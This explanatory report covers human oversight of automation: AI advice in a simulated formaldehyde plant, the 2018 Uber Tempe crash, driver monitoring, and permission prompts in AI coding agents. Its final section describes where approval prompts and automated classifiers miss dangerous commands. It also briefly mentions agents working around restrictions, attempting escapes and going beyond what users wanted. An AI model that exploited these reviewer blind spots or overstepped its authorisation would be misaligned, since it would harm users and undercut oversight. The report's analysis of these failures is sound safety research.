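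Supervising AI agents adds a difficulty that the 1993 participants did not have. They could tell whether an engine gauge was out of range by looking at it. Someone who supervises an agent may look at the right valve at the right moment and still not know whether the agent's adjustment is a mistake. Researchers have since studied tasks that require more of this judgment, testing AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant and permission prompts with 1,053 users of coding agents.

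## An experiment with AI advice in a formaldehyde plant control room

Researchers in Turin and Dublin had 92 people handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and gave some of them an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The AI could not move a valve itself, so operators could veto a recommendation by ignoring it. People with the AI dealt with the two simpler faults much faster but did no better at the hardest one. The researchers did not deliberately include any bad advice, so the experiment shows more about how people use good advice than about whether they would veto bad advice.

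### The plant and its three faults

The plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Its control room has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. A pump draws the methanol from a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space left. If too little nitrogen flows in, the pressure in the tank falls. Air can then enter and form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

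Two of the faults affect this tank. In the pressure-control fault, the automatic nitrogen control fails and the operator has to set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen fault, the main supply fails and the operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start. Meanwhile, the operator has to slow the pump so that the pressure falls more slowly.

The cooling fault is harder. The cooling-water control in the heat recovery section fails, and adjusting it by hand doesn't work either. The operator should call a supervisor, who sends someone to repair it on site. Meanwhile, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating and tripping for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

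Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. They trained for an hour and then faced the three faults in one of four groups of 23:

- The basic group had unranked alarms and procedures on paper.
- The prioritised group had alarms ranked by importance, with procedures still on paper.
- The on-screen group had ranked alarms and procedures on a screen.
- The AI group had everything the on-screen group had, plus the AI's advice.

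Each group had one more kind of support than the previous one, so comparing consecutive groups shows what each kind added. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) makes these comparisons for 87 of the participants.

### How the AI produced its advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI's main part, an influence diagram. This network of probabilities links faults, control settings, physical values such as pressure, and possible accidents. The researchers built it largely from the plant's physical equations.

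The AI detected a fault by looking for readings that do not belong together. For two readings, the measure of conflict is:

Conflict = ln[P(A) × P(B) ÷ P(A and B)]

Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 3.5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 3.3% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so in the model they coincide only 0.95% of the time. The conflict is ln(3.3 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.2, and any positive value signals a problem.

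The AI then adds a possible fault to the readings and recalculates. Suppose a control fault is present 1% of the time, and all three things coincide 0.85% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide only 0.033% of the time, so the conflict falls to ln(0.033 ÷ 0.85) ≈ −3.2. The fault explains the readings, and the AI reports it. (These probabilities are invented.)

For each remedy, the AI multiplied the value of each possible outcome by its probability and added up the results. It then recommended the remedy with the highest total. It also predicted the state of the plant over the next ten minutes, so it could warn the operator before an alarm sounded.

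The diagram could give settings only as ranges. For the pressure-control fault, it recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and a reinforcement learning agent narrowed this to 5.6. If the agent's value had fallen outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range. This check catches a bad value from the agent but misses a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which agent the system consults.

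### Results for alarms and procedures

The table lists the differences that met the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added support had no effect.

| Support added | Pressure-control fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | None | Fewer errors, longer "response time", less accurate settings, more alarms acknowledged and silenced |
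| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, better overall performance, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened | Faster reaction, response and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

Prioritised alarms helped most in the flood, where they lowered the error rate (p = 0.034). An error meant letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated the chance of success at 22% for the basic group and 52% for the prioritised group. The priority labels at Milford Haven gave operators little such help.

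The prioritised group's longer response time in the flood means that it kept control for longer, because Amazu and colleagues define response time differently for this fault. They use the time of the operator's last action before the temperature spiked, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, and also call it "survival time". A longer time is therefore better, although they treat it as a drawback.

On-screen procedures made no significant difference to the error rate for any fault. They are easier to update and search, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to prevent accidents.

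The three comparisons involved 96 tests, and the paper reports no correction for multiple testing. If none of the support had any effect, about five tests would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. 25 did, so some of the effects are almost certainly real. A strict correction would require p to be below about 0.0005. The AI group's faster reactions and recoveries in the two tank faults meet that standard, but the lower error rate with prioritised alarms does not. Ranking alarms plausibly helps in an alarm flood, but someone should repeat the experiment before a plant relies on the size of the effect.

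### What the AI added

People with the AI responded much faster. In the pressure-control fault, they switched to manual control after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for people with only on-screen procedures. In the nitrogen fault, they took 63 seconds instead of 267. Some of the time saved came from the AI's early warning, which let them act before the alarm.

The AI did not significantly change the error rate for any fault. Nearly everyone handled the pressure-control fault without it, which left almost no room for improvement. The cooling fault left plenty of room, but the only significant difference there was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. That group also lost control earlier, after 680 seconds on average instead of 788, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

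The researchers' two statistical models disagree about which group did best in the flood:

| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Basic | Prioritised | On-screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian network that prioritised alarms with paper procedures work best in very complex situations. The regression ranks the group with that setup third, but it treats the group number as a quantity from one to four, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from group to group. Neither model is a good reason for a plant to return to paper procedures, or to expect AI advice to get operators through an alarm flood.

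The evidence on workload is also weaker than the papers' conclusions suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a noticeable reduction in workload, but the AI did not significantly change the overall score on a standard workload questionnaire. Of the questionnaire's six components, only frustration was lower with the AI.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, found that people with the AI had pupils 5 to 9% smaller during critical alarms (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so the AI may have made the work easier. But pupils also respond to light, and people with the AI were looking at a different part of the screen. Even if they were making less effort, the reason could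 be that the AI had relieved them of tedious searching or that they had stopped thinking about the plant.

### Whether the AI reduced situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated their own awareness, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the AI. During each fault, an observer asked them what was happening, what they intended to do and what would change as a result. The AI group scored significantly lower on these questions.

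Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI, while those who followed the ordinary procedures took longer but understood the problem better. This would fit the loss of awareness reported in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues.

But the two groups answered different questions, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. People without the AI had to say which alarm to check first and why a particular alarm had gone off, while people with it had to say what the AI's advice was about and whether it was clear. The AI group also got their first question as early as the second minute, while many of the others got theirs around the sixth. The lower scores could therefore come from the questions or their timing.

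Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that awareness increased, but in the results that it decreased. They also found that, within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely had better awareness, which one would not expect if following advice made people stop thinking. Perhaps people who understood the plant could also see that the advice was good. All these papers use data from the same experiment, so they can't confirm each other's findings. The experiment has not established that AI advice reduces awareness, although such an effect is plausible.

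### How people used the advice

Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and some turned to it only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. Others were slow to notice a suggestion, or skipped steps and failed to fix the fault.

These observations in *Lessons Learnt* are informal and include no counts, but they show that people can reject advice for poor reasons. The AI's instructions were a shortened version of the procedures, adapted to the state of the plant, so an operator could mistake a missing step for a contradiction. Rejecting good advice for this reason is also a veto error.

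Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them. This would make operators think for themselves first, but they would lose some of the early warning that probably made the AI group so fast. As a compromise, the system could announce the fault at once and show the remedy only on request.

One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. During the cooling fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to. Operators may do no better when an AI gives the same instruction during an alarm flood.

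### Would people veto bad advice?

None of the papers reports giving participants a deliberately wrong recommendation. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as human error. On that measure, a participant who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would have scored worse than one who followed it.

However, the AI's first answer was not always right. In the nitrogen fault, it initially attributed the fault to the control valve and corrected this after ten seconds. In the cooling fault, it first recommended manual control, which did not work, and then recommended calling the supervisor. These were reasonable troubleshooting steps, and the AI revised them without anyone having to object. The experiment therefore measures how people depend on advice that is good or soon becomes good, and it cannot show how many would have stopped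 a dangerous recommendation.

The same simulator could test this. Participants would first use the AI for several hours while it gave only correct advice. Then the tank's pressure sensor would stick at a high reading, and the AI would recommend cutting the nitrogen flow while the real pressure was falling. A second gauge would show the true pressure, so participants would have evidence for vetoing the advice. Another group would face the same stuck sensor without the AI.

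The researchers would record how many people in each group cut the nitrogen, how long the others took to decide against it, and who had looked at the second gauge. Each person should get only one bad recommendation, because the students in the life-support experiment became much more watchful after the first missed fault. The test should also include some correct recommendations that look strange. Otherwise, a participant who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

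The simulator already records much of the necessary data. It logs whether the operator accepted each recommendation, according to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). But the groups would have to be larger. If 20% of people cut the nitrogen without the AI and 50% did so with it, the researchers would need about 39 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also recruit working operators instead of students.

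Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the plant's logs to predict when an operator was about to fail, and report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. They suggest that the AI could then offer to take over, with the operator's confirmation. The operator would then have to decide whether to approve the takeover when the model predicts they are least able to judge it.

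## The 2018 Uber test crash in Tempe: monitoring that lapsed on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system that chose the car's speed and steering, so the system was closer to today's AI agents than MCAS was. The driver had a better override than the 737 MAX pilots, because braking or turning the wheel switched the system off at once, and it stayed off until she engaged it again.

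### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
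| 5.6 | Labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
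| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver is steering | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

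The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects with that label usually move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

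Uber's automated driving system never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its drivers to expect such pedestrians, so it had good reason to design for them.

### The second without braking

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software suppressed braking for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the driver time to take over, but the driver received no alert when it began.

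If the hazard remained after that second, the car braked as hard as Uber's limit allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how much this mattered. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact:

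Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With Uber's limit: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

With the car's full braking: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

The software could not avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit, so it did not brake hard. Full braking might just have stopped the car in time. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. By the end of that second, less than four metres remained.

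The alert was useless, because nobody can respond to a hazard in a fifth of a second, and the driver had already looked up. A process plant could not count such an alarm as a protection layer.

### How the driver became the last safeguard

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

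Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but the British group Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

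Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It called this an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

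The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons. Uber told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but rarely checked whether they did.

### What the investigators found

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity. The camera did not show the phone, so the NTSB inferred what she was looking at from her gaze and the streaming records.

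The safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. But the NTSB analysed her gaze only on the crash trip, so its figures do not show whether her attention had declined over those trips. Streaming a show was also more deliberate than missing gauges in the laboratory experiments, where participants neglected one assigned task for another.

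Uber's test cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

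Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

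In its findings, the NTSB described disabling the Volvo system, suppressing the braking and removing the second person as decisions that increased the risk of testing on public roads. It did not include them in its separate statement of cause.

### Who took the blame

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after the crash, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. According to LAist, she pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

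In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people often blame an automated system's failure on someone who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, quoted by EPIC, the human operator absorbs the blame, which "protects the integrity of the technological system". This can happen by accident or by design. John Naughton applied the idea to the Uber driver in a newspaper column excerpted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*.

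Elish's idea arguably does not fit the safety driver, who had a clear view of Herzberg, a working brake and a rule against using her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out the extra time a braking car takes to reach the point of impact. The driver therefore largely had the means to intervene and access to the necessary knowledge, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Elish's idea fits the crew of Lion Air 610 much better, since nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

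But a driver who followed every rule could have had the same crash. Suppose she had left her phone at home and spent three seconds recording an event on Uber's tablet, starting when the car came out of the curve before the crash site. She would have looked up about 0.9 seconds before the impact, too late to stop. Elish's description would then fit well, because the company's own procedure would have taken her eyes off the road.

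The driver deserves blame for watching a show instead of the road, but so does Uber, whose design required that all 254 of its Tempe drivers never look away at the wrong moment. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using their phones. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's part. Replacing her would not have changed the suppressed braking or put a second person in the car.

### What changed at Uber

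Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had resolved both technical objections to using the two systems together by changing its own radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. The new software no longer suppressed braking or discarded an object's previous positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

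The NTSB said the second person and the camera "begin to address" the lack of oversight, but it had no comparison of crash rates with one person and with two. Colleagues often make poor checkers, as the Process Safety Leadership Group warned about process plants, but it is easier to notice that the person beside you is watching television than that they have misdiagnosed a fault. Companies that run vehicles with nobody aboard need another way to do both jobs.

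### Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

Most of the evidence since then comes from partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed but require the driver to keep watching. Their owners have no supervisor or three-week training course. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reviews studies of real driving, the latest from 2025. Many found that drivers were more likely to do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on.

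IIHS (2024), a US road safety institute, found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes.

Older monitoring systems inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The institute followed 14 people during their first month with one such system, Tesla's Autopilot, and summed up the research in the title *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Newer systems follow the driver's eyes with a camera, which is more direct but still far from perfect.

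In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Both cars had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. In the 30 seconds before impact, both drivers had received at least one alert to watch the road.

Ford's system alerted drivers who looked away from the road continuously for five seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classified the driver as attentive.

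The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. Cars must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard would probably have given another warning. That warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already looked back at the screen after two alerts.

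The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the camera system recorded that a person looking at the phone was looking through the windscreen.

These monitoring systems were not unusually bad. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of 14 systems met all the driver monitoring requirements, but Ford's came very close. The ratings may not describe the exact software in the crashed cars. A camera can only detect where drivers' eyes are pointing, not whether they have understood what they see.

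The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The US has no such requirement, but in March 2026 the NTSB recommended one for all new partly automated cars. It would cover repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in the driver's line of sight.

Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This result comes from a survey, not from observed driving, but it is consistent with the laboratory finding that people monitor automation better after doing some of the task themselves.

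## Permission prompts in AI coding agents: approval tested on 1,053 people

Unlike the Uber car, which didn't need its driver's approval to keep going, AI coding agents often pause before a risky action until a programmer approves it. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a test of this kind of approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

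### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programmer's computer. To fix a bug, it may read files, edit code and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start programs, install software or delete folders. Reviewing the finished code does not replace checking these commands, because an agent could upload a file of passwords while fixing the bug and the code would look the same.

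In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation describes the action ("Run the test suite"), shows the exact command and asks whether to proceed. The programmer can reject the command or approve it, and when approving can also turn off the prompt for similar commands or hand later approvals to an automated reviewer. Commands that only read files usually run without a prompt.

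Two of the three ways to approve an action also turn off future prompts. When a programmer turns off the prompt for a shell command, the agent saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project, so a decision made while tired can remove a veto point for months.

The prompt may also reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of file damage by agents and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval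 prompts in commercial products show this kind of raw command on a single line.

AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions, so something outside the agent should enforce the veto, as an independent shutdown system does in a gas plant. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, whereas telling the model never to delete anything changes only what it tries to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate check that the company has added to its own tests of new models. The check blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

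### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

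The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. Given the same commands, it blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
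|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have blocked six more commands, raising the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The difference is probably because the commands that the classifier rated harmless also looked harmless to people. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates, as if the classifier and the testers were independent protection layers, would overestimate the safety of the combination.

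Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fall is consistent with approval fatigue and is the best measurement of it so far. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, some of the fall could reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

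Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. Some may not have understood it, while others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. If a company's programmers responded as the testers did early in the session, reducing the number of prompts to prevent fatigue would still leave the company with a weak check.

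The experiment measured only how often reviewers missed dangerous commands, not how often they blocked safe ones, so a useless reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% missed in the later experiment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not authorise overwriting its history.

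### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requested actions are safe.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous. Among 10,000 prompts there are ten dangerous commands, and a reviewer who blocks 13.6% of them lets most of them through:

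Dangerous commands approved = 10 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6

The next table compares this reviewer with others, assuming that all of them approve every safe command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands approved, out of 10 | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every dangerous command | 0 | 99.900% |
| Blocks 89%, like the classifier | 1.1 | 99.911% |
| Blocks 13.6%, like the average tester | 8.6 | 99.986% |
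| Blocks 5%, like a tester after 50 prompts | 9.5 | 99.995% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 100% |

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who sees 100 prompts a day would meet a dangerous one every ten working days. A perfect reviewer's approval rate would be only a tenth of a percentage point lower than that of someone who approves every prompt without reading it. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the approval rate will be nearly useless as a measure of attention whenever dangerous commands are rare.

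At a 97% approval rate, users would reject 300 of the 10,000 prompts, and at least 290 of those rejections would be of commands that were not dangerous. People have many other reasons to reject a command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

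In Anthropic's comparison of plans and commands, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read plans more critically. But many of these rejections are probably ordinary revisions, because the option for turning a plan down, "No, keep planning", lets the user ask for changes. The rejections don't show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or turned off the prompt for some shell command, but this figure combines people who bypassed the prompts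 entirely with people who only turned them off for routine tests.

People delegate more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

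In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm did so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. People who knew of security incidents involving agents also did so more often, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and answer more prompts, though the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they provide no evidence that people in safety-critical work are automatically more careful.

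People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed the actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of these. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts. Unwanted actions also came up at least every few minutes, so participants were mostly spared the difficulty of spotting something rare. The actions were milder too, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

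### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A permission prompt is about one step, but programmers also have to judge the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

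Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. People who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking participants whether they were sure. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

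Most failures happened even though participants had made some effort to check the work. They made at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, examined a risk specific to the task in 40, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other routes. The largest drop was from 65 to 40, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work instead of examining a task-specific risk.

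In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask how the code might be wrong, and telling them to check more carefully may not prompt that question. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realize what it meant, much like the students in the life-support experiment who opened every relevant reading and still followed the faulty diagnosis.

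A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it only suggestive, which seems right. If a single success does undo the effect of a failure, occasional reminders that agents make mistakes will achieve little.

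### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

Anthropic concluded that people should stop approving routine commands. Starting on 14 August 2026, it made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans, and its *permission modes* documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex that gives final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

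The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

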